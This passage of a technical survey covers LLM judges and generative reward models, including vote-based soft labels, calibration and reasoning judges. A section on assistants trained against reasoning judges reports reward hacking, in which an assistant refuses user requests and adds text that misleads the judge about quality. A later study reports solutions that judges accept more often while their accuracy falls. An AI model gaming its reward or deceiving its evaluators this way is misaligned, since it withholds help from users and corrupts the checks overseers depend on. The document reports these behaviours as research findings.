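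Overconfidence seemed to matter more on hard problems. In training on only the problems that the model usually failed, the better judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28, although 17% were correct. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 for training with the answer key, but each was run only once, so the difference could also be due to chance. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. The judge scored wrong answers too high and correct ones too low, and moving its probabilities toward the middle would have narrowed the gap further.

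## Can several sampled rationales restore the lost uncertainty?

Sampling several rationales can partly restore the lost uncertainty. If a judge writes several rationales for the same pair, the share that favor A can reveal doubt that is missing from a single near-certain verdict. This works only when the rationales lead to different verdicts on close pairs. Some judges reach the same verdict nearly every time, even when it is wrong, so sampling more rationales from them restores very little.

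### How sampling works and what it costs

Self-consistency replaces greedy decoding with random sampling. The judge generates n rationales for one pair, each leading to its own verdict. The label is either the share of verdicts for A or the average of the verdict probabilities. The choice hardly matters once those probabilities have saturated near 0 or 1.

The choice matters more for a judge that answers directly, because its probabilities still show a margin. Badshah and colleagues combined direct answers from both response orders in two ways, by averaging the probabilities and by checking whether the verdicts agreed. Accuracy was the same, but averaging ranked right verdicts above wrong ones more reliably in all 12 tests. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, AUROC was 0.78 with averaging and 0.68 with agreement.

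The vote share estimates p, the judge's average probability over all the rationales it could write. With n sampled rationales, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows this error for p = 0.7. Its costs are based on Lee and colleagues' figures for GPT-4, with a prompt of 830 tokens, a rationale of 61 tokens, and the responses shown in one order.

| Rationales | Standard error | Rationale tokens | Cost if every call pays for the prompt | Cost if the prompt is paid for once |
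|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 61 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 305 | $0.14 | $0.04 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 976 | $0.46 | $0.08 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 6,100 | $2.86 | $0.39 |

Halving the error takes four times as many rationales. Sampling 16 rationales in each order, and paying for the prompt each time, would have cost about $0.91 per pair, more than the $0.67 for a human annotator. A judge with a thinking mode writes much longer rationales, so paying for the prompt only once would save a smaller share of the cost.

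Sampling a few rationales can remove most of the extra error from relying on a single vote. If p is the true probability that A is better, a label of exactly p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), and a label based on n votes has p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n). For p = 0.7, the error is 0.21 for the exact label, 0.42 for one vote, 0.25 for five votes and 0.22 for 16.

Small samples exaggerate the winner's lead. When each response is equally likely to win a vote (p = 0.5), the winner gets on average 69% of the votes in a sample of five and 60% in a sample of 16. Small samples can also be unanimous, which gives a share of 0 or 1, the same as a hard label.

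*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) estimates probabilities from sampled choices because a chat model's token probabilities may not stay calibrated after training. The judge, gpt-6-luna, made four choices per prompt, and all four agreed on 73–79% of prompts. Adding half a vote to each side gave all of those prompts odds of 9 to 1 (4.5 to 0.5), the most extreme odds that four choices can give with this method. A preference that would hold in 90% of samples therefore often gets the same label as one that would hold in 99.9%.

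Asking the judge once in each response order already samples two rationales, so saturated labels cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1 when averaged. If the judge has no position bias and p = 0.7, the label would be near 1 for 49% of such pairs, near 0.5 for 42% and near 0 for 9%.

### Conflicting early results

Bai and colleagues averaged the probabilities from five sampled rationales and reported a "further small boost" in accuracy over reasoning once. Lee and colleagues found the opposite when PaLM 2 compared summaries:

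| Rationales per order | Temperature | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (greedy) | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1.0, the judge samples tokens in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, and lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens. Lee and colleagues also limited each draw to the 40 most likely tokens.

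The 5.2-point loss at temperature 1.0 is far larger than the sampling error. Having too few rationales didn't cause it. Using 4 rationales instead of 16 changed agreement by at most 0.4 points, so the average had already settled.

Lee and colleagues suspect that random sampling produced poorer rationales, though they found no common pattern when they read them. In one example, someone's adopted kittens turn out to have a parasite, Giardia. At temperature 1.0, the judge preferred Summary 2 for mentioning the diagnosis, which actually appears only in Summary 1. With greedy decoding, the judge chose Summary 1.

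Averaging can't repair the damage when a higher temperature makes most rationales wrong, because it moves each label toward the verdict that most rationales support. If 60% of the rationales for a pair are right, more votes make the label more likely to be right, but if a higher temperature lowers that share to 45%, adding votes increases the chance of a wrong label.

Several differences could explain why Bai and colleagues saw a gain:

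- **Baseline.** Lee and colleagues compared their averages with a greedy rationale. If the single rationale in the constitutional AI test was a random sample, averaging had noise to remove. A single rationale sampled at 0.7, set against 16 at 0.7, would have separated the effect of averaging from that of temperature.
- **Model.** The constitutional AI judge had been through RLHF, while PaLM 2 had only instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probabilities, so its random samples may stray less from its best reasoning.
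- **Task.** Researchers had decided the right answers to the constitutional AI questions. The summaries had no such fixed answers, only the choices of annotators who often disagree.

There may also be little to explain. With only 438 questions, a small gain could be chance.

Both results concern only accuracy, so neither shows whether averaging produced better soft labels. If every greedy label were 0.99 and 78.0% were right, their Brier score would be 0.216, where lower is better. If the labels at temperature 1.0 all had a calibrated confidence of 0.728, their score would be 0.198. Even the labels from the least accurate row in the table could therefore have been better for training.

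### Why 5 to 4 is not 9 to 0

Dadkhahi and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to combine the votes. Their judges were thinking models that could choose A, B or a tie. A wins a majority vote whether the count is 5 to 4 or 9 to 0, so they fitted a small statistical model that uses the whole count.

The model extends Bradley–Terry, the standard model behind the reward model's sigmoid, with Davidson's provision for ties. It starts from two numbers:

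s = ½ log[(votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1)]

t = log[(tie votes + 1) / (all votes + 1)]

The first measures A's lead, and the second rises toward 0 as ties become more common. They determine a weight for each outcome:

- A is better: e^(βs)
- B is better: e^(−βs)
- Tie: ν × e^(γt)

Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives a probability. β sets how much the lead counts, ν how common ties are to begin with, and γ how much the judge's own tie votes count. Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted these three values on a random 5% of each dataset, typically 50 to 100 labeled pairs. They used a proper scoring rule that resembles the Brier score but accounts for the order A, tie, B.

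For a set of pairs that test factual accuracy, they describe an intermediate fit with ν of about 33, and the average β and γ were 1.07 and 1.22. With nine votes and no ties, t is log(1/10), or −2.30, and the tie weight is 33 × e^(−2.81) = 1.99. The rest follows from the lead:

| | 5 to 4 | 9 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.09 | 1.15 |
| Weights for A, tie, B | 1.10, 1.99, 0.91 | 3.43, 1.99, 0.29 |
| Probabilities of A, tie, B | 0.28, 0.50, 0.23 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 |
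| Expected error of answering "A" | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Expected error of answering "tie" | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Decision | Tie | A |

The error is 2 for naming the wrong winner and 1 for confusing a win with a tie. The method gives the answer with the lowest expected error.

Dadkhahi and colleagues used these probabilities to reach a decision when evaluating models, but the probabilities could also serve as soft labels. Counting a tie as half a win gives 0.52 for the 5–4 vote and 0.77 for the 9–0 vote, compared with raw shares of 0.56 and 1.00. The exact values would be unreliable, though, because when the calibration pairs were repeatedly chosen at random, the middle half of the fitted values of ν for this task ranged from 8.7 to 1,000.

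The next table gives the mean error for Gemini 2.5 Flash with 12 votes. The first six sets come from RewardBench 2, where a tie means that both responses are acceptable or neither is. In the two translation sets, the correct label is the majority of six human ratings. The "Always tie" column follows from the proportion of ties in each set.

| Pairs | Always tie | Majority vote | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
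| Factuality | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.451 |
| Focus | 0.505 | 0.403 | 0.287 |
| Mathematics | 0.502 | 0.384 | 0.285 |
| Precise instructions | 0.500 | 0.552 | 0.414 |
| Safety | 0.502 | 0.402 | 0.285 |
| Ties | 0.284 | 0.158 | 0.081 |
| English to German | 0.763 | 0.648 | 0.588 |
| Chinese to English | 0.817 | 0.527 | 0.497 |

The calibrated method beat majority voting on all eight sets, with the largest gain on factuality. Most of that gain came from learning how common ties are, since 53% of the factuality pairs were ties but majority voting declared a tie on only about 6%. Always answering "tie" would have done almost as well as the calibrated method on that set. On the other seven sets, the calibrated method did much better than always answering "tie", so the counts must have carried information about individual pairs.

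Whether more votes helped depended on how the method used them. Going from 4 votes to 12 lowered the calibrated error on every set but raised the majority-vote error on factuality from 0.615 to 0.647. Going beyond 12 votes brought little further improvement. On the Chinese–English translations, Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the judge with eight human raters, taking the majority verdict of the other raters as the correct answer. The judge beat four of the eight raters with 2 votes and seven with 12.

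Higher temperatures helped slightly here, unlike in Lee and colleagues' test. With 20 votes, the factuality error was 0.458 at temperature 0.1 and 0.435 at 0.9. At low temperatures the rationales are nearly identical, so their votes contain less information about uncertainty. The best temperature for choosing a winner may therefore be too low for measuring uncertainty.

The raw counts also depend on the prompt's wording. Gemini's share of tie votes on the same pairs ranged from 12% to 38% across three versions of a translation prompt. The fitted values corrected for such shifts, but values fitted on translations usually worked poorly on RewardBench 2, and vice versa. Each new task therefore needs its own labeled pairs, though even 20 were enough to beat majority voting comfortably on the two sets that Dadkhahi and colleagues examined most closely.

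### Do vote shares match human preferences?

Radharapu and colleagues tested raw vote shares against people's choices between chatbot answers. Each judge reasoned ten times at temperature 0.7, and its confidence was the share of votes for the winning verdict. The table compares the calibration error of these shares with that of the confidence the judges stated in words. All five judges are general-purpose models.

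| Judge | Vote share | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 0.065 | 0.194 |
| Llama 8B | 0.143 | 0.166 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| Llama 70B | 0.223 | 0.121 |
| Llama Scout | 0.325 | 0.089 |

Voting gave Qwen fairly good calibration but left Llama Scout badly calibrated. Qwen's good calibration did not hold on JudgeBench, where its vote shares had an error of 0.198, compared with 0.107 for its stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues found that voting could make Llama judges overconfident and Qwen and GPT-OSS judges underconfident. The answer formats also differed, so the model family may not explain this difference. The Llama judges named a winner, Qwen scored each response, and GPT-OSS used a five-step scale with a tie in the middle.

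Even when vote shares are well calibrated, the votes may not split on the pairs that divide people. Ni and colleagues tested this on five datasets with several human labels per item, including one of preferences between chatbot answers. They estimated the human split from ten sampled answers or by asking the model to state the proportion. In 120 matched comparisons, some without reasoning, the stated proportion tracked human disagreement better 95% of the time. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

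The wording of the question probably explains much of this. Ni and colleagues sampled answers to a prompt that asked for the most likely human label. A model that predicted 60% of people would choose A should answer "A" in all ten samples. A prompt that asks which response is better has the same problem. The votes split when the judge is uncertain which response is better, which is different from predicting that people would disagree.

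A judge can vote unanimously even when two responses are closely matched. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of strong responses 50 times each. When the judges scored the responses separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. About 14% of votes went against the majority, but these were spread very unevenly across pairs. GPT-4o-mini was unanimous on 8 pairs and GPT-4.1-mini on 10, while votes on a few pairs split almost evenly. Either the judges detected differences in direct comparison that their separate scores didn't reflect, or a 50–0 vote greatly overstates how much better the winner is.

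Yagubyan also found that it took 11 votes on average to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time. This figure is a guide for identifying which response the judge prefers, but measuring how strong the preference is takes more votes.

Agreement between samples is also only a modest guide to correctness in tasks other than judging. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions and found a rank correlation of 0.31 between agreement and correctness. The correlation for stated confidence was 0.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

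### Errors that every rationale shares

Sampling several rationales reveals a judge's uncertainty only when the rationales lead to different verdicts. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the correlation between errors in repeated votes by the same judge. A correlation of 1 means that the votes on any given pair are either all right or all wrong. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges.

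More votes therefore barely improved accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B got 46.3% of pairs right with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The chance that two of its votes on the same pair disagree is 2 × 0.463 × 0.537 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between votes. For Qwen3's range of ρ, this is 1% to 3%. The vote share would be close to 0 or 1 on nearly every pair, even though the majority was wrong more than half the time.

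If the correlation between votes is ρ, n votes are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Five votes count as 1.04 independent votes when the correlation is 0.95, and as 1.3 when it is 0.70. No number of votes can count as more than 1/ρ. Using different models as judges helps, but less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did little or no better than its best member.

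For some judges, swapping the order of the responses reveals much more uncertainty than sampling a second rationale. The swap changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts. Dadkhahi and colleagues therefore split their votes evenly between the two orders. On the English–German translations, this gave an error of 0.552, compared with about 0.58 when all 12 votes used the same order. Allowing ties also helped, reducing Gemini's lean toward the first position from 14.5% to 3.1% on 336 translation pairs that people had rated as ties.

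Swapping the order of the responses can't remove a preference for longer ones. Yang and colleagues tested for this preference by padding responses with harmless filler, and measured a bias of 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. A calibration set like the one Dadkhahi and colleagues used could lower the judge's confidence overall, but it couldn't identify the affected pairs, because the fitted model uses only the vote counts.

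## How do reward models trained to reason before scoring behave?

Reward models that reason before scoring usually predict held-out labels better than non-reasoning models trained on the same data, though often by less than 5 points. Their training mostly rewards correct verdicts, and that reward is highest when the judge is certain every time, even about close pairs. Such training can therefore remove the disagreement between rationales that sampling depends on. A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Two experiments published in 2026 trained assistants against reasoning and non-reasoning judges and reached opposite conclusions.

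### A judgment followed by a verdict

Ordinary reward models are often called scalar reward models, because they output a number. A generative reward model writes text instead. It produces a judgment J, which plays the role of the rationale, and then a verdict v. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, give the probability of the two together as:

P(J, v | x) = P(J | x) × P(v | x, J)

Here x is the prompt with the response or responses to judge. The second factor is the probability of the verdict, which is close to 0 or 1 once J names a winner, so any remaining uncertainty is in the first factor. Training a generative reward model changes both factors, whereas prompting a judge leaves its weights and learned tendencies unchanged.

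Most training recipes combine some of these steps:

1. Imitate good judgments. A model writes a judgment for each labeled example, and the researchers keep the ones whose verdict matches the label. The reward model then learns to reproduce that text, including the verdict.
2. Prefer correct judgments to incorrect ones. Two judgments of the same example form a pair, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. DPO raises the probability of the first relative to the second.
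3. Reinforce correct verdicts. The model writes several judgments of one example, a program compares each verdict with the label, and training makes the judgments that scored above the group's average more likely. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

In their basic form, all three steps rate a judgment only by its verdict.

### The first designs

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to check solutions to mathematics problems. Their direct version answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. Their reasoning version checks the solution step by step before answering. For the grade-school problems, it was trained on rationales written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. Keeping only the rationales that reached the right verdict didn't filter out enough bad ones, since a guess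 is right half the time, so they also gave Gemini a correct solution to use while writing.

In the test, each model picked the best of 32 solutions. After training only on grade-school problems, the reasoning version picked correctly on college mathematics 56.1% of the time, compared with 53.0% for a scalar model. Its lead was 3.5 points in abstract algebra and 0.5 in elementary mathematics. The direct version did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, so most of the gain came from reasoning rather than from replacing a number with a word.

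Those results use the average score over 32 rationales. At all three model sizes Zhang and colleagues tested, averaging two rationales beat using a single greedy one. In three examples of wrong solutions, the scalar model gave scores of 0.999, 0.84 and 0.83, while the reasoning model's averages were 0.0015, 0.25 and 0.44. If each verdict was near-certain, the rationales disagreed about the last two solutions, with about 8 of the 32 accepting the second and 14 accepting the third. Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to show errors that the scalar model missed, so we can't tell from them how common such disagreement is.

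Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, applied the idea to preferences between chatbot answers. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and used 61,000 labeled pairs.

| Model | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Untrained, immediate verdict | 52.3% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8% |
| Scalar reward model | about 73–74% |
| Trained, immediate verdict | about 73–74% |
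| Trained to imitate its own correct judgments | 67.4% |
| Trained to prefer correct judgments to incorrect ones | 73.9% |

On familiar data, reasoning brought no advantage over a trained model that answered immediately. Mahan and colleagues found the benefit on unfamiliar tasks, where generative models did much better than scalar ones. All the generative scores are majority votes over 32 samples, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much came from voting.

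*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge short stories. Imitating its own correct judgments raised the model's accuracy only from 60.0% to 60.7%. Imitating a larger model's reasoning brought it to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO brought it to 83.2%. A model seems to need practice on wrong judgments as well as correct ones.

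A third design from 2024, Critique-out-Loud by Ankner and colleagues, keeps a scalar output. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model learns to write critiques by imitating a much stronger model, and an added layer takes the response and its critique as input and outputs a score. That layer is trained on preferences, as in an ordinary reward model. The score therefore comes from this layer rather than from the probability of a word that the critique has already made predictable, although a one-sided critique can still push the score to an extreme.

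### The 2025 models

In 2025, reinforcement learning became the main method. Huang, He and colleagues (2025) give an unusually complete comparison in *Think-J*. They selected 707 difficult and varied examples and had DeepSeek-R1 write a judgment for each. They then discarded its long deliberation and trained their judge to imitate only the short explanation at the end.

They then tried two ways of improving the judge. In the first, a second model wrote the missing half of each pair by arguing for the opposite of the judge's verdict, whether the judge was right or wrong. They then trained the judge with DPO and further imitation. The second way was reinforcement learning, mainly with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

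The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models with the same starting point and training data. HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 are collections of human preferences.

| Base model and data | Scalar | Critique-out-Loud | Verdict only | Imitated reasoning | Think-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 79.7% | 80.4% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 83.9% | 80.6% | 54.6% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
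| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 79.0% | 77.2% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 83.5% | 79.8% | 85.3% |

Think-J beats the better of the two non-reasoning models (scalar and verdict only) by 0.2 to 3.0 points. This comparison slightly favors Think-J because Huang and colleagues report whichever of their two methods did better. The advantage was clearer when they trained on the lowest-quality quarters of HH-RLHF, where the scalar model fell below chance while Think-J stayed fairly stable.

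The judge did worse when its training text included the long deliberation. On HelpSteer2, the Llama judge reached 84.1% after reinforcement learning when it was first trained on the short explanations, and 78.7% when it was first trained on the full text.

DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, writes its own principles for each case, critiques the responses, and then votes over several samples. J1's training uses GRPO and encourages the same verdict in both response orders. RM-R1 writes at length, averaging about 900 tokens per RewardBench pair in the 32-billion-parameter version based on DeepSeek's model.

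In scores collected by Zhu and colleagues, reward models trained to reason before scoring did not consistently outperform scalar ones. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to style, the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 82.7%, compared with 73.8% for the best scalar model. On JudgeBench, J1 scored 60.0% and the scalar model 70.2%. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 73.1% on RM-Bench and 64.8% on JudgeBench. The models had different training data, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

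### Why a correctness reward breeds certainty

Consider many close pairs that the judge can't tell apart, where the label names A with probability p. Let q be the probability that the judge chooses A, averaged over all the rationales it could write. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is:

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

The expected reward increases linearly with q whenever p is above 0.5, so the best choice is q = 1, however closely matched the pairs are. With p = 0.55, a judge that always chooses A gets an average reward of 0.55, while one that matches the labels by choosing A 55% of the time gets 0.505. Training an immediate verdict on the same labels with log loss would have its optimum at q = 0.55.

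Since q is the probability of choosing A averaged over rationales, q = 1 means that every rationale ends in A. When a prompted judge saturates, its uncertainty can show up as disagreement between runs, even though each run is nearly certain of its verdict. A correctness reward reduces both the disagreement between runs and the uncertainty within each one. At the optimum, sampling more rationales would never show that the pair was close.

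Training rarely reaches the optimum, and progress toward it is slow on close pairs. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the gradient on the log-odds of A is q(1 − q)(2p − 1), where q is the judge's probability of choosing A and p is the probability that the label favors A. At q = 0.5, this is 0.025 for p = 0.55 and 0.225 for p = 0.95. A judge whose training stops early could therefore be certain about clear pairs but still divided on close ones.

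Repeated imitation drifts the same way. Suppose the model keeps only its judgments with the right verdict and learns to reproduce them exactly. Each round then multiplies the odds of A by p / (1 − p). If p and the starting q are both 0.55, q reaches 0.60 after one round and 0.90 after ten. Training on one rationale for every label, regardless of which verdict the model would have chosen, avoids this drift.

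Asking for scores instead of a winner doesn't necessarily help. Huang and colleagues also had the judge score both responses from 0 to 100 and based its reward on the gap between the scores. The judge learned to give extreme scores, such as 0 or 100, and accuracy fell by about 3 points for both base models. The same algebra explains the extreme scores. If a gap of m earns m for a correct verdict and −m for a wrong one, the expected reward is m(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the verdict is correct. Whenever p is above 0.5, the largest possible gap maximizes the expected reward.

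A reward for matching a labeled score can instead favor moderate scores. If the label is equally likely to be 3 or 7 and the penalty is the squared error, the judge's best strategy is to answer 5 every time, which means putting all its probability on that token.

#### The conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, studied the same reward in models that solve mathematics and coding problems, not in judges. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though it solved more problems.

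They also offer a proof that an optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. The proof shows that such a model is optimal, but a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. For a judge, this means that rationales can differ in wording without affecting the reward, as long as they lead to the same verdict.

Their second result is that adding a calibration objective to the reward can conflict with improving accuracy. An overconfident model can improve its calibration by lowering its confidence. Improving accuracy means making correct responses more likely, which raises average confidence if those responses tend to be the confident ones. Models trained with two earlier methods that combined the objectives had lower calibration error but solved fewer problems than models trained with ordinary GRPO. Ma and colleagues avoid the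 conflict by rewarding the reasoning and a stated confidence separately.

The result depends on correct responses having higher confidence. Qi and colleagues found that some of the Qwen3.5 judges they tested were more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their correct ones. For these judges, the formula implies that the two objectives would agree.

#### Do the rationales still disagree?

Few studies measure how often a judge's rationales disagree before and after this training. Raychev and colleagues report only that voting over 5 or 16 judgments gave their GRPO-trained judges "modest further gains", and they used a single judgment in each response order when training assistants. One would expect modest gains if the rationales mostly agree, but also if the votes split mainly on pairs where the majority is no better than a guess, so disagreements need to be counted directly.

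Some methods deliberately reward agreement. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes a judge trained without human labels, partly by rewarding critiques that are consistent in meaning. Benchmark scores rose by 1.3 and 1.6 points for the two additional base models in the study. Such training can make a judge more accurate but its vote shares less informative.

The loss would matter most where vote shares are used directly to compute a reward. Mahan and colleagues suggest using the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), as the reward, where p is the probability that a response beats a fixed reference response. If p is the response's share of 32 votes, 24 votes give a reward of 1.1, 31 give 3.4, and all 32 give an infinite reward. If a judge's rationales always agreed, the reward would need a cap, and every win would then earn the same reward.

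### Generative judges at the large laboratories

The Chinese laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot now use generative judges to train their main models. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 has no scalar reward model. The model in training acts as its own generative reward model and follows written rubrics. Moonshot's Kimi K2 also critiques its own responses against rubrics, in pairwise comparisons. For Kimi K3, an agentic judge writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

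Agnihotri and Kapoor note that neither laboratory reports whether its judges are calibrated, and that the Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. Their company builds judges that output calibrated probabilities, so they have a commercial interest in pointing this out.

A tournament needs only the winner of each comparison, so it can work without calibration, but it also treats a narrow win like a clear one. If the same model is both assistant and judge, and reinforcement learning makes it more certain of its answers, as it did in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, its judgments may become more certain too.

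### What assistants learn from reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small assistants using rewards from judges that scored responses either immediately or after reasoning. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. The reference judge also evaluated the trained assistants.

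The main risk in such training is reward hacking, where the assistant's reward keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. In the agreement scores below, 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Assistants, as the reference judge scored them |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Severe reward hacking |
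| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Severe reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Kept improving |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Kept improving |

Judges' agreement on a fixed set of responses did not predict whether they led to reward hacking. The judge with the highest agreement led to it, while the one with the lowest did not. Judges that imitated reasoning averaging 43 tokens led to worse reward hacking than those averaging 200 tokens, and judges averaging 982 tokens produced the best results.

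But the apparent success was another form of reward hacking. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B assistant trained against a reasoning judge. In all of them, the assistant declined the user's request and added text that misled the judge about the quality of the response. The method also worked on GPT-4.1. With that model as judge, the assistant scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Adding a warning about the trick to the reference judge's instructions did not stop it.

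Imitation may explain this result. A judge that learns the reference judge's reasoning probably also learns its blind spots, so an assistant that finds a way to fool it can also fool the reference judge. The judges that learned only from correct scores had different weaknesses, and the reference judge detected when assistants exploited them.

Raychev and colleagues got the opposite ranking in creative writing. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was trained on votes for Reddit stories and gave verdicts without reasoning. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some through imitation to answer immediately and others through GRPO to reason first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. They then trained assistants with an online form of DPO, in which the judge repeatedly chooses between two new responses from the current assistant.

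In seven of eight comparisons, training against the judge that answered immediately produced the better assistant at its peak. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head matchups. The difference was statistically distinguishable from zero in five of the eight comparisons. Assistants trained against reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, losing 130 points compared with 60 for those trained against judges that answered immediately.

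More judge training did not always help either. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced the better assistant.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The reasoning judges in the creative-writing study were trained with GRPO alone, and judges trained that way also led to reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In both studies, the winning judges matched the reference judge in whether they reasoned before answering. The reference judge reasoned in one study and answered immediately in the other. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that shared preferences could explain part of their result. When they had a different, larger model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the assistant trained without reasoning in 42, which is no clear preference.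 Neither study used human evaluators.

The judge's certainty could also have contributed, though nobody has tested this. Online DPO uses only the winner, so the verdict probability doesn't enter the loss. But it can affect which response wins, because a judge that samples its verdict and gives A a probability of 0.55 would sometimes choose B. Raychev and colleagues asked for a verdict in both response orders and dropped pairs whose verdicts canceled out. If the two verdicts were independent, A would win about 60% of the remaining close pairs. A judge that had become fully certain would choose A in all of them and push the assistant much harder toward a trivial difference.

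Using soft probabilities as the reward does not protect an assistant from a weak judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics against judges that answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning. The reward was the probability of "Yes", adjusted at the start of training to match how often the solutions were correct. Across 12 combinations of judge and model, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. Under a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller model's solutions rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Training the larger model on the answer key with the same settings raised its accuracy by 5.4 points.

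A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, giving it a score of 0.82. Writing out the sum would probably have exposed the mistake. Wang found that judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong ones by the end (rank correlation −0.69).

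## Does the written reasoning determine the verdict or justify one already reached?

Written reasoning sometimes determines the verdict and sometimes justifies one already reached. In mathematics and code, reasoning reverses many verdicts, usually for the better, so it must help determine them. But judges also write plausible reasons for verdicts they based on something else, such as a label giving a response's date.

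The difference affects whether a near-certain label is justified. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.55 only because A comes first. If the judge then finds a real mistake in B while reasoning, a probability of 0.99 may be fair. If it only defends its first leaning, the same 0.99 turns a slight bias into a near-certain label and raises the reward model's target gap from 0.2 to 4.6. A judge that always defended its first leaning would be no more accurate after reasoning, so none of its added confidence would be justified.

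A rationale is faithful if it gives the considerations that actually produced the verdict. It is sound if its claims are true and support the verdict. If a judge prefers a response for its emojis and its rationale gives that as the reason, the rationale is faithful but not sound.

### The case for readable decisions

Bai and colleagues used chain of thought to make AI decisions easier to understand as well as more accurate. They warned that handing supervision to AI could obscure how decisions are made. Human preference labels have a similar problem, because nobody can read tens of thousands of them and summarize what a model would learn from them.

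The same work also gives a reason for doubt. In an earlier training stage, a model criticized and then rewrote its own harmful responses. Bai and colleagues read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that the critiques often made "inaccurate or overstated criticisms", but the rewritten responses were still generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to the result, so the critique probably didn't produce the improvement. These were self-critiques rather than rationales for preference labels, but a model trained with RLHF to be helpful wrote both.

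An unfaithful rationale can still help a human reviewer, who can check its claims against the responses. Anyone who read PaLM 2's rationale about the long-distance girlfriend could have caught the false claim about her graduation. But a reviewer can't catch an influence that the rationale omits. The reward model doesn't benefit from the rationale, since it learns only from the label.

### How often does reasoning change the verdict?

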